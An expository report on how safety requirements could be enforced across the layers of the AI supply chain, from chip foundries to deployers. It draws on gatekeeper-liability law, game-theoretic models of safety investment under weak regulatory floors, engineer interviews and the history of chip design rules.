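# Where safety can be enforced in a divided AI supply chain

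## The layers of AI production and what it takes to enforce a rule at one of them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is produced and delivered through a supply chain, and each stage of the chain is a layer. One company designs the chips that AI models run on, and another manufactures them. A cloud company installs the chips in data centres and rents out their computing power. A developer uses that power to train a model, and other businesses build the model into products or use it themselves. The supply chain is modular when separate firms run the layers and deal with one another through agreed interfaces. An interface is whatever one layer hands to the next, together with the specification it must meet. Examples include a chip layout in a format that a factory accepts, and a connection through which a program sends text to a model and gets text back.

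Part of this structure comes from ordinary software. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how software companies moved from writing whole programs to assembling parts that other firms run as online services, so that each supplier keeps control of its own part after the sale. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, see the same long shift towards specialisation and outsourcing in AI and take it as a sign of a healthy industry. The shift also makes rules harder to enforce, because the firm that could prevent a harm is often not the firm that foresees it.

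### One chatbot, five layers

A hospital wants a triage chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to come in at once, book an appointment or stay at home. This example is invented, but *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a company sells a British hospital a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and buys the tool's voice recognition model from someone else.

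The chatbot's chain starts with a chip designer. Most designers of AI chips are fabless, meaning they own no factory. The designer receives forecasts and requests from its large customers, designs the circuit, provides the software that lets programmers use the chip, and sells finished chips. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). The designer knows which cloud company or server maker placed the order, but much less about that buyer's own customers and nothing about the hospital.

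The designer sends a chip layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The foundry makes the chips using a process that very few companies have mastered, then delivers them to the designer. Its engineers can judge from the layout roughly how powerful a chip will be, but the foundry normally doesn't know where the chips go after delivery.

A cloud provider then buys the chips, adds buildings, electricity, cooling and networks, and rents out the computing power. The largest providers are general-purpose clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, while newer companies called neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips. A provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing.

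The model developer rents that computing power, adds data, engineering and months of training, and sells access to a general-purpose model, usually through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text, the developer's model returns an answer, and the developer charges for the traffic. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues found few if any checks on who such customers were or what they intended. The hospital's triage conversations pass through a system the developer runs, so the developer could in principle read them, but it would not know whether a nurse reviews the advice or whether the patient is real. If the model were open-weight, the developer would publish the trained parameters and anyone could run or alter a copy without sending traffic back, so the developer could not read the conversations.

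A deployer is any organisation that builds a model into a product or uses one in its work, so the last layer in this example includes both a software firm and the hospital. The software firm fine-tunes the general model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case old triage records. It adds instructions, a user interface and a link to the booking system, and sells the hospital a subscription. The hospital knows the patients better than anyone else in the chain, but it knows less about the model than most. It decides which patients see the chatbot, at what hours, and who checks its advice.

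Cobbe and colleagues call this limited visibility the accountability horizon. A firm may understand little about companies even one or two steps away in the supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations are passed imperfectly down a chain of AI firms and can leave the recipient with a misunderstanding that matters in practice. They also found that a base model provider's design choices affect the products other firms fine-tune from its model. The software firm therefore inherits the provider's design choices and may misunderstand the explanations it receives of them.

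### How divided the chain is at the end of 2026

Manufacture is the most concentrated layer. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC with 5.4%. These shares cover every sort of chip, including cheap parts for televisions. AI processors need advanced manufacturing processes, and customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity in its 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean newer generations). TSMC does have challengers. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung, which both design and make chips, brought 2-nanometre products to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. However,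 the Intel and Samsung products were processors for laptops and phones, not data-centre AI chips made in volume for outside customers.

*AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) whose chips make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips, and puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is only a proxy for the cloud market, since a company may keep its chips for its own use, and Meta has rented capacity from outside clouds since late 2025.

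Model developers are harder to rank by a single number, but computing power gives a rough idea. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024) that would match a given stock of chips on paper. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Deployment is spread among many companies, since connecting a product to an existing model takes far less money and skill than training one. The large cloud providers have millions of customers.

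Google comes closest to running the whole chain. It designs its own AI chips (TPUs), owns the data centres, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its products. At the end of 2025 it held more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs, and its research arm Google DeepMind used a little under half of it. If the hospital bought its chatbot straight from Google, one company would cover chip design, cloud, model and most of the product. But Google does not manufacture the chips, and it pays the chip company Broadcom to supply them. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Amazon covers less of the chain, with its own Trainium chips in its own cloud.

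Independent AI developers began by renting computing power from cloud providers. When Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023, OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud. Since then, developers have been moving towards the hardware layer. xAI is the one frontier developer whose chip holdings Epoch AI tracks alongside those of the big cloud companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, describes three events from two days in late October 2026. OpenAI announced plans to buy TPUs. Oracle became the first big provider other than Google to offer them to its cloud customers. Anthropic disclosed computing commitments of roughly $400 billion that involve TPUs in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. A developer that buys its own chips takes over part of the cloud provider's job, and the provider loses a customer it could have monitored. Google now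 supplies chips to companies whose models compete with Gemini. Because firms are combining layers in some places and opening them to outsiders in others, it is unwise to treat each layer as a separate set of companies.

### Three kinds of risk

The hospital's chain can do harm in quite different ways.

Access risk is harm that follows from who obtains chips, computing power or models. Suppose a reseller obtains some of the chips meant for the hospital's cloud provider and ships them to a weapons programme that the law bars from buying them. This is called diversion. The harm comes entirely from who now owns the chips, not from any fault in the chips or the chatbot. Access risk also arises when a criminal group rents an hour on the hospital's cloud under a false name.

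Model risk comes from what a model can do or tends to do, whoever deploys it. The general model behind the hospital's chatbot might tend to agree with people who play down their symptoms, and it would do the same in an insurer's helpline and a fitness app that also run on it. It might also be able to walk a user through making a poison, a capability that comes with the model even though no hospital wants it. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition service. If it performs badly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it has the same fault.

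Use risk comes from how a particular product is built and used. The software firm might set the threshold for "come in at once" too high to keep the waiting room quiet, or the hospital might run the chatbot overnight with nobody reviewing its advice. The same model would not harm patients if it were used in a tool for drafting recruitment adverts.

Real cases don't always fit neatly into one category. Suppose a woman with an unusual pattern of heart-attack symptoms follows the chatbot's advice to stay at home. The model may have learned from records in which most heart patients were men, which is model risk, or the software firm may never have tested the product on women, which is use risk. Quite possibly both happened. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a customer in the hospital's position may struggle to find out where in the chain a fault arose, why, and what it can do about it. The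 classification is still useful because the three risks become visible at different layers. For example, a shipping record can reveal a diverted chip but not a bad threshold.

### Leverage and incentive

A firm at one layer of AI production can enforce a safety requirement if it can detect a breach and stop it by refusing or withdrawing something the offender cannot easily replace.

The hospital passes all three for use risk in its own wards. Its staff can notice that the advice is bad and switch the chatbot off, which stops it. The hospital can do almost nothing about a flaw in the underlying model. It can cancel its subscription, but the developer has many other customers, so losing one will barely affect it. Cobbe and colleagues give the general rule that when one firm depends on another more than the other depends on it, the less dependent firm has more power. According to Brown, this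 matters for regulation because the companies that deal directly with customers, often small businesses, may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk that arises there.

TSMC, at the other end of the chain, is in the opposite position. A chip designer it turned away would have very few other places to go, so its refusal would have a large effect. But TSMC can't see the chatbot's triage advice, and it could stop the chatbot only by stopping production of the chip, which would also stop every harmless product that runs on it. TSMC therefore has strong leverage over who may have advanced chips made, but it can't usefully enforce rules about what a chatbot does on a hospital ward.

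The effect of a refusal also depends on the market. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. While that lasts, a buyer whom one supplier rejects cannot easily switch to another, and the supplier loses little because other buyers are waiting for the same chips. The general sale of TPUs has the opposite effect because it gives buyers another option. A cloud company that Nvidia refused to supply in 2023 had worse alternatives than it would have in late 2026. More competition among chip designers helps buyers but weakens each designer's ability to enforce rules.

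A firm with leverage may still lack an incentive to use it. Its incentive is what the firm itself gains by enforcing a requirement, or loses by not enforcing it. A cloud provider earns money for every hour its chips run, so it loses revenue immediately when it turns away a suspicious customer, while the harm it prevents would mostly have fallen on others. Concern for its reputation, the risk of a lawsuit, or the fear that a scandal will bring stricter regulation may still give it reason to refuse. A firm may also have a commercial motive for enforcing a safety requirement. Google could gain commercially from refusing chips to a rival developer, so if it announced a refusal on safety grounds, outsiders would find it hard to trust that safety was the reason.

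### When the law should make a supplier responsible

Where the incentive is missing, the law can create one by making the supplier answer for its customer's wrongdoing. The standard analysis comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who defined gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He had lawyers and accountants chiefly in mind, whose help a company needs for many of the transactions in which it might commit fraud. A gatekeeper in this sense is a firm that the law makes responsible for preventing wrongdoing by its customers or suppliers. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, who carried the idea over to the internet, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing the duty:

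1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private incentives to police it are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as the friction that a gatekeeper's checks cause for honest customers.

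Under the second condition, a new legal duty should fall on a firm that has leverage over its customers but no reason of its own to police them. If a firm already has good reasons to police its customers, the duty would add expense and change little.

The hospital does not meet the first condition on the list for relying on a distant gatekeeper. It has an address, a licence and an insurer, so a regulator who objects to its night-time arrangements can penalise it directly. The chip smuggler, by contrast, works through a foreign shell company that will have dissolved before any prosecutor contacts it. Penalties on him therefore deter little, which makes the supplier who can refuse to sell to him a much more promising point of enforcement.

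Otherwise promising gatekeepers most often fail the third condition. Zittrain's history shows how technology can remove a gatekeeper. Copyright owners won their 2005 US Supreme Court case against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but the victory had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that kind of software. Newer file-sharing networks often had no central website or service to shut down. The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position. After release, a copy on the software firm's own server works whether or not the developer approves, so the developer could not comply with a duty to cut off bad users. Any workable duty has to apply before release.

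To detect bad triage, a cloud provider would have to read patients' conversations and judge them medically, which would be expensive, probably unlawful in many places, and far outside its expertise. Zittrain raises the same difficulty about the operators of early online bulletin boards, who would have had to assess the truth of whatever their users posted.

Kraakman described different roles for gatekeepers. A bouncer refuses to deal with parties who fail some simple test. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client, and monitors and influences its conduct in more complicated ways. A whistleblower reports what it detects to the authorities. These roles fit the AI layers fairly well. A chip designer that checks buyers against a list of banned organisations acts as a bouncer. The software firm, which works with the hospital month after month, could be a chaperone. A cloud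 provider that notices an unexplained surge in a customer's computing could be a whistleblower without having to decide what the surge means.

Badly designed legal duties can discourage a firm from monitoring. In 1991 a US court rejected a defamation claim against the online service CompuServe because it saw the company as a passive conduit for its users' posts. Four years later a New York court held a rival, Prodigy, to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy screened posts to keep its service family-friendly. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress soon overrode the decision by statute, but the same problem can arise in AI. A model developer that monitors traffic for dangerous medical advice has a reason to stop if monitoring makes it liable for whatever it misses.

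In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, the legal scholar Andrew Tuch (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability of any kind is difficult to justify. It supplements penalties on the wrongdoing firm and its staff, and is worth having only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than other arrangements would. Whether it does depends on many complex conditions that are hard to establish. Tuch also notes the familiar problems that gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongs, and that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. AI has a similar financial dependence, with a single developer's commitments to one type of chip running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

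Tuch was assessing a remedy that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels modelled on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report suspicions to a regulator and in return would gain immunity for what they reported. The threshold for reporting is low, so a gatekeeper finds it harder to plead ignorance and must speak up before its ties to the client grow strong. The immunity creates a problem however courts read it. If they read it narrowly, a bank that reports a suspicion about a share offering has recorded that it saw a warning sign, and may then have to investigate more thoroughly than if it had kept quiet. If they read it broadly, the bank can file its report and stop looking. Tuch still supports the proposal, but adds that gatekeepers on the same transaction should share information, since each may hold too little to suspect anything alone. In the hospital's chain, the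 cloud provider has the usage records, the developer has the text of the conversations, and only the hospital knows which patients returned in worse condition.

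## What splitting production does to the incentive to invest in safety

When production is split, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the benefit, so it does less than a single owner of the whole chain would. Suppose the developer of the general model behind the hospital's chatbot could spend $1 million training the model not to agree with patients who play down their symptoms, and buyers would pay $1.5 million more for the improved chatbot. A single owner would do the training and gain $500,000. If the software firm sells the chatbot and the developer receives half of the extra revenue through its fees, the developer would spend $1 million to earn $750,000, so it would leave the model as it is. The software firm makes the same calculation about its own testing. Mortgage lenders that sold their loans to investors had a similar reason to skimp on checking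 borrowers.

### A game with one developer and one deployer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, put this problem into a game. A regulator moves first and announces any floors, meaning minimum safety levels, for either firm. The two firms then agree how to share the revenue. The developer builds the model to a safety level β0, and the deployer raises it to a final level β1. Buyers pay an amount that rises in step with β1. The two firms' profits are:

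U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0²

U_D = (1−δ)rβ1 − c1(β1−β0)²

The developer is G (for "generalist") and the deployer is D (for "domain specialist"). The developer receives a share δ of the revenue, buyers pay r for each unit of safety, and c0 and c1 set the cost of safety work at each stage. These costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the one before.

The game is easiest to solve from the end, starting with the deployer's choice. If r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the firms split revenue equally, so that δ is 0.5, an extra unit of safety earns the deployer 0.5. The deployer adds safety until the next unit would cost that much, which happens at 0.25, whatever the developer did earlier. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875 after costs.

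Laufer and colleagues do not model an integrated firm, but their formulas can be applied to one. It would keep all the revenue, so it would earn 1 from an extra unit of safety, compared with 0.5 for each separate firm, and it would put 0.5 into each stage. Safety would reach 1, twice the level in the divided chain, and profit would be 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the two separate firms combined.

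Changing how the firms split the revenue doesn't close the gap. If the developer got 80% of the revenue, it would contribute 0.4 and the deployer 0.1, and the total would still be 0.5. The gap is wider in longer chains. Five firms sharing the revenue would still contribute only 0.5 in total, because their shares add up to one, while one company running all five stages would contribute 2.5. This comparison overstates the gap in the real AI chain, since a foundry can do little to improve a chatbot's medical advice, but it shows the direction of the effect.

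### How a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose the regulator now requires the deployer to reach 0.49, just below the 0.5 the two firms were already achieving together, and asks nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 even without its help. It therefore cuts its safety effort from 0.25 to zero, which saves 0.0625 in costs and reduces its revenue by only 0.005 because the product is slightly less safe. The deployer does all the safety work and is left with a profit of about 0.005, and the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

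The loss is larger at some other floors. With an equal split, the developer prefers to stop working whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor just above 0.375 would leave the product about a quarter less safe than with no regulation. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing.

The table applies the formulas to several arrangements, always with the revenue split equally between the two firms.

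| Arrangement | Developer's effort | Deployer's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the deployer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
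| One integrated firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 in total | |

A strict floor on the deployer alone produces a safe product but leaves the deployer with no profit. The developer contributes only 0.29, just enough to keep the deployer from quitting, because both would earn nothing if it quit. A real software firm that made no profit would probably not stay in the market for long.

The 0.49 result above assumes an equal split. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the firms renegotiate once they know about the floor, and choose the split that gives them the highest combined profit. The developer's share rises to 351/400, about 88%, and it still contributes 0.245, nearly as much as before. Safety again drops to 0.49, and the deployer again earns nothing. So safety can fall even when the developer keeps contributing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, for every split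 in which both firms get something, some weak floor on the deployer lowers safety, and that the range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows.

Floors on both firms have the opposite effect. With 0.5 required of the developer and 1 of the deployer, the product is as safe as an integrated firm would make it, and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms couldn't achieve this just by promising each other to do as much. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the deployer would earn 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25 and only 0.25 by keeping its promise. If the deployer broke its promise, the developer would earn 0.125, less than if it had never agreed, so it won't agree. The floors solve this problem by making both firms' contributions mandatory. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

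They also studied a version in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and solved 49,686 variants by computer. Weak floors aimed mainly at the deployer still backfired, and the floors that made both firms better off fell about equally on the two. When safety work made performance more expensive and only the deployer had a floor, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the deployer. This is a bad division of labour for model risk, because deployers usually know little about the model.

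### Several deployers in competition

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about what the market does without regulation. Tsoy's game has one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that all put the same model behind their customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking costs the agency money, through lost reputation or fines. The game runs in this order:

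1. The developer decides how much data to collect for safety training, n.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add, k.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Only the deployers pay for accidents. The developer invests in safety because a safer model is worth more to its customers, so it can charge them higher fees. Tsoy's formula for each deployer's best choice is:

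k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k_m is the total amount of safety training a deployer wants its product to have. It rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of data. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general training carries over to the deployer's particular task. Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer collects 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to the travel agency, which adds 50 of its own. If the developer collects 10,000, they are worth 100 and the agency adds nothing. The chatbot's total is 100 in both cases, and it would be higher only if the developer collected more than 10,000.

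Competition can push deployers to invest more in safety than is good for the industry's profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency gains more than the industry does, because its rivals lose the customers it takes. If five deployers sell products that are about halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each values a given cost saving about 2.3 times as highly as the five would if they acted together.

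"Overinvestment" here is judged without counting customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products. When those gains are included, the five deployers invest slightly less than would be best, and it takes at least eight such deployers to exceed that level. This benchmark still omits any harm to customers from accidents that the firms don't compensate. More competitors also lower k_m, because each firm sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents.

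The developer may invest too little for two reasons. First, it pays for the training before it negotiates fees, and once the money is spent, each deployer gives up only part of what the training is worth to it. Second, the training benefits all the deployers, but each bargains alone and pays nothing for the benefit to the others. If the developer gets half of the gain from each deal, charges flat fees, and ρ is again 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the whole chain's profit. As long as the deployers are topping up to 100, this shortfall leaves the product equally safe but makes safety more expensive, because five firms each pay for work that one could have done for all of them.

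Weak floors don't backfire in Tsoy's game as they do in Laufer and colleagues' game. A floor below k_m changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their leaving out competition between deployers. Judging from the formulas, a more specific reason seems to be how the deployer responds when the developer cuts its effort. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the deployer adds 0.25 however safe the developer's model is, so the product gets worse by the amount the developer cuts, and the developer loses revenue. A floor removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's game, the deployer aims for a total and makes up the shortfall anyway, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back.

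The disagreement therefore depends on how deployers behave, which one could observe. If they test the finished product and keep working until it is good enough, as Tsoy assumes, a weak standard for deployers does no harm. If they add a fixed set of checks, such as a disclaimer and a standard filter, regardless of which model they bought, a weak standard might lower safety. In both games, a minimum standard for the developer does not lower the safety of the final product, although Tsoy warns that an overly strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

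Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, add that how much deployers fine-tune a model depends on what they compete on. They study two deployers that fine-tune the same developer's model, such as two companies selling legal assistants to law firms. They analyse product quality, which would include safety only where customers can recognise it. If the developer's prices are held fixed, deployers lower their prices, earn less from each improvement and do less fine-tuning when customers care more about price differences. They do more fine-tuning when customers care more about quality differences.

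The developer can soften the first effect by charging less for fine-tuning. When computing and data preparation are cheap, though, this isn't enough, and fiercer price competition leaves customers worse off overall. Qian and colleagues expect the problem to grow as computing costs fall. In their game, policies that help customers compare quality always benefit customers, and they also raise the developer's profits and reduce the deployers'. Deployers would therefore probably resist publishing comparable safety results, and developers would object less.

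### What the games leave out

All three games depend on customers noticing quality or safety and either paying for it or punishing firms for accidents. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the whole incentive comes from r. If buyers valued safety half as much, the divided chain would reach 0.25 and the integrated firm 0.5. If they didn't value it at all, neither would do any safety work. Merging the firms solves the problem of sharing the benefit, but it doesn't help buyers tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one.

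There is good reason to think that customers often can't tell how safe an AI product is. Qian and colleagues note that customers can't easily predict how often a product will make things up, and that some sellers exaggerate. They cite DoNotPay, which advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and faced a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a July 2026 analysis, points out that users may not know about failures that firms further up the chain have already found. The hospital might gladly pay for a chatbot that misses fewer heart attacks, but it would need the software firm's test results, and perhaps the developer's too, to know which chatbot that was.

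Harm to people outside the transaction is a larger omission. When a criminal uses the general model to plan a poisoning, the victim is neither the deployer nor the hospital, and no buyer would have paid extra to prevent it. Suppose each unit of safety in the first game also spares outsiders harm worth 1, the same amount buyers pay for it. The best level for everyone together would then be 2, but the divided chain still reaches 0.5 and the integrated firm still reaches 1. As the harm to outsiders grows, the division of the chain explains a smaller share of the shortfall, and buyers' unwillingness to pay to protect outsiders explains a larger share. Access risk and the worst kinds of model risk would therefore remain a problem even if one company owned every layer.

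In an extension of the game, Tsoy includes uncompensated harm to customers and finds that counting it doesn't always justify more safety investment. Safety work lowers a deployer's costs, so the deployer sells more, which exposes more people to any accidents that training can't prevent. A somewhat safer chatbot that many more patients use could in principle cause more total harm than the original. But the extra investment is worth making when training can remove most of the accidents.

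Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and models smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Catastrophes weaken the link between harm and cost in another way, because a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the companies building the most advanced models will be "judgment-proof" in this sense. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it, so even a perfectly enforced duty to compensate victims would give it a small fraction of the incentive it should have. The same paper counts the spillovers of safety research among the industry's distortions. A developer that discovers a better way to stop models from deceiving people bears the cost of the research, but its competitors may use the result, so the benefit is divided between rivals as well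 as between layers of the supply chain.

Both safety games also assume that a regulator can measure safety and punish any breach. If it can't, the weak floor in Laufer and colleagues' game could do much more damage. Suppose the developer stops its safety work because it expects the deployer to reach 0.49, but the deployer ignores the rule. The deployer adds only the 0.25 that is profitable for it, so the product ends up half as safe as it was before regulation. The developer earns 0.245 if the deployer complies and 0.125 if it doesn't, compared with a certain 0.1875 if it keeps doing its share. A developer that cares only about its average profit would therefore stop its safety work whenever it thought compliance was more than 52% likely. In this game, a rule is most dangerous when developers expect deployers to obey it and many deployers don't.

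Law can also change who bears the cost of accidents. Drawing on the economics of accident law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several firms could each reduce a harm, any firm the rules exempt will invest too little in reducing it.

### What engineers said about whose job it was

The games describe firms that calculate their own interests, whereas *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) examines how engineers thought about responsibility in practice. It draws on interviews with 27 people who worked on AI at eight companies, from small startups to multinationals, at three universities and on six open-source projects. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, so they reflect an industry in which most deployers adapted smaller, more specialised models.

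The engineers readily accepted that AI could cause harm, but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. A researcher who had found a better way of tuning machine-learning models saw no misuse specific to his method. One participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines, who cannot stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation knew that translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to deal with it and thought the final responsibility belonged to the client who deployed the system.

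People nearer the end of the chain felt more responsible, though they too passed some of the responsibility on to others. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry said his firm checked its customers, and he worried about depending on Facebook's headsets. He was also glad that programme managers stood between him and the people who used the software.

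These attitudes resemble the developer's behaviour under a weak floor, but the developer in the game relies on the deployer because the law forces the deployer to act. The engineers relied on the next person without any such assurance. If the next firm assumes that the model it bought is already safe, nobody does the safety work. Tsoy's deployers, who measure what is missing and supply it, would be exceptional among the people Widder and Nafus met. One participant said he had no time in a normal week for responsible AI. Some teams handed the paperwork about a model's limits to contractors. A participant working on an open-source framework knew his current clients but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000.

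Reputation had the opposite effect. One company cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its software unethically, and the engineer who described this thought that bad publicity affected profits directly. Others believed that a reputation for responsible AI helped win sales. In the terms of the games, publicity increases the loss from an accident, and so the amount of safety work worth doing, at least for harms that journalists are likely to notice. Personal knowledge also mattered. An engineer who looked at a client's videos saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the "object tracking" system the client wanted would record their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client left.

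Widder and Nafus's sample of 27 volunteers, all but one of them men, can't show how common these attitudes are. They also recorded what engineers believed, which may differ from what their companies spend on safety. Later studies suggest that the problem has persisted as the technology has changed since 2022. *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025), a study of professionals who use large language models at work, found a broken chain of responsibility from developer to user. Participants took laborious manual precautions, and a corporate lawyer whose company had no formal policy described working in a "gray area". This gives some support to Tsoy's picture of downstream firms making up for what upstream firms leave undone, although here it was individual employees who did so, and they had little power to fix the model.

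For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues spoke to 71 people across the chain about transparency and explanations. They recommend that developers work out who needs which information and why, and note that some of these people are often forgotten. The study is about information rather than safety duties, but a deployer can't improve a model's safety without knowing where the model falls short.

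### Sellers who earn by the chip or by the hour

The developer in these games has at least some stake in how safe the finished product is, but chip designers and cloud providers have less. Nvidia charges by the chip and a cloud provider by the hour of computing, and neither charges more when the hospital's chatbot gives better advice. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a firm whose income doesn't depend on the final safety level has no share in the benefit and does no safety work for the product.

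Suppliers that sell by volume still have an indirect incentive to invest in safety. The developer in Qian and colleagues' analysis also charges by use, and it benefits from better products because they attract more customers, who then use the model more. A chip designer might likewise sell more chips if AI products in general were safer. But one bad triage chatbot won't noticeably reduce orders for chips, and the designer would share the benefit of preventing it with every other supplier. An accident serious enough to turn the public against AI as a whole would hurt all suppliers, but each would lose only its own part of the business and could hope that the others would take the necessary precautions.

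The way developers charge can weaken even their own incentive to invest in safety. In Tsoy's game, they invest more when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge per token, a small unit of text. A per-token fee raises the deployer's cost for each sale, so the deployer loses business to its rivals. With five deployers and moderately similar products, each dollar the developer collects this way costs the deployer about $1.17. The developer therefore recovers less of the value of its safety work.

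For access risk, earning by volume gives the seller a reason to ignore warning signs, since a diverted chip brings in as much money as a legitimate one. Suppose a customer with a suspicious story wants to rent computing power that would earn a cloud provider $5 million in profit, and there is a 1% chance that the customer would use it to cause $1 billion of damage to other people. Refusing would prevent an average of $10 million in damage, twice the provider's lost profit. But if the provider expected to bear only 1% of the damage, through lawsuits and a worse reputation, refusing would save it an average of $100,000 and cost it $5 million. While chips are scarce, though, refusing costs the provider much less.

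## How chipmaking split into design and manufacture, and where responsibility went

Foundries also sell by volume, but most of the wafers they deliver are good because buyers can test them and refuse to pay for bad ones. Chipmakers took decades to work out this arrangement, and it covers less than it seems to.

### From one firm to two

The chip industry began with very little division of labour. According to *Semiconductors*, by Macher, Mowery and Di Minin, for about two decades large firms such as AT&T and IBM designed their own chips, built most of the machines that made them, and put the chips into computers they sold or leased. Specialised makers of manufacturing equipment appeared by the early 1960s, but design and manufacture stayed closely tied until about 1980.

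One reason was that a designer had to know the factory. A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and every factory has limits on how fine a pattern it can reproduce. If a designer draws two wires too close together, they may merge. Engineers write these limits down as design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire or the minimum gap between two wires. In the 1970s the rules were long lists of lengths that differed for each factory and went out of date whenever the factory improved its process.

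Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, found a way round this in 1977. Conway (2012), in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, recalls realising that the rules should be ratios instead of lengths. She expressed every dimension as a multiple of one basic unit, called lambda. If the rule is that a metal wire must be at least three lambda wide, a factory with a lambda of 3 microns needs a 9-micron wire, and a factory with a lambda of 1.5 microns can make the same drawing at half the size. Using one unit for everything wasted some space on the chip, because the limits differed from layer to layer, but it let a designer draw a chip without knowing exactly which factory would make it.

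Conway's collaborator Carver Mead, of the California Institute of Technology, called for a "clean, standard interface" between many small design groups and a few advanced manufacturers, whose plants were becoming too expensive for most firms to own (Mead, 1979). Mead and Conway's textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), taught a generation of engineers to design chips this way.

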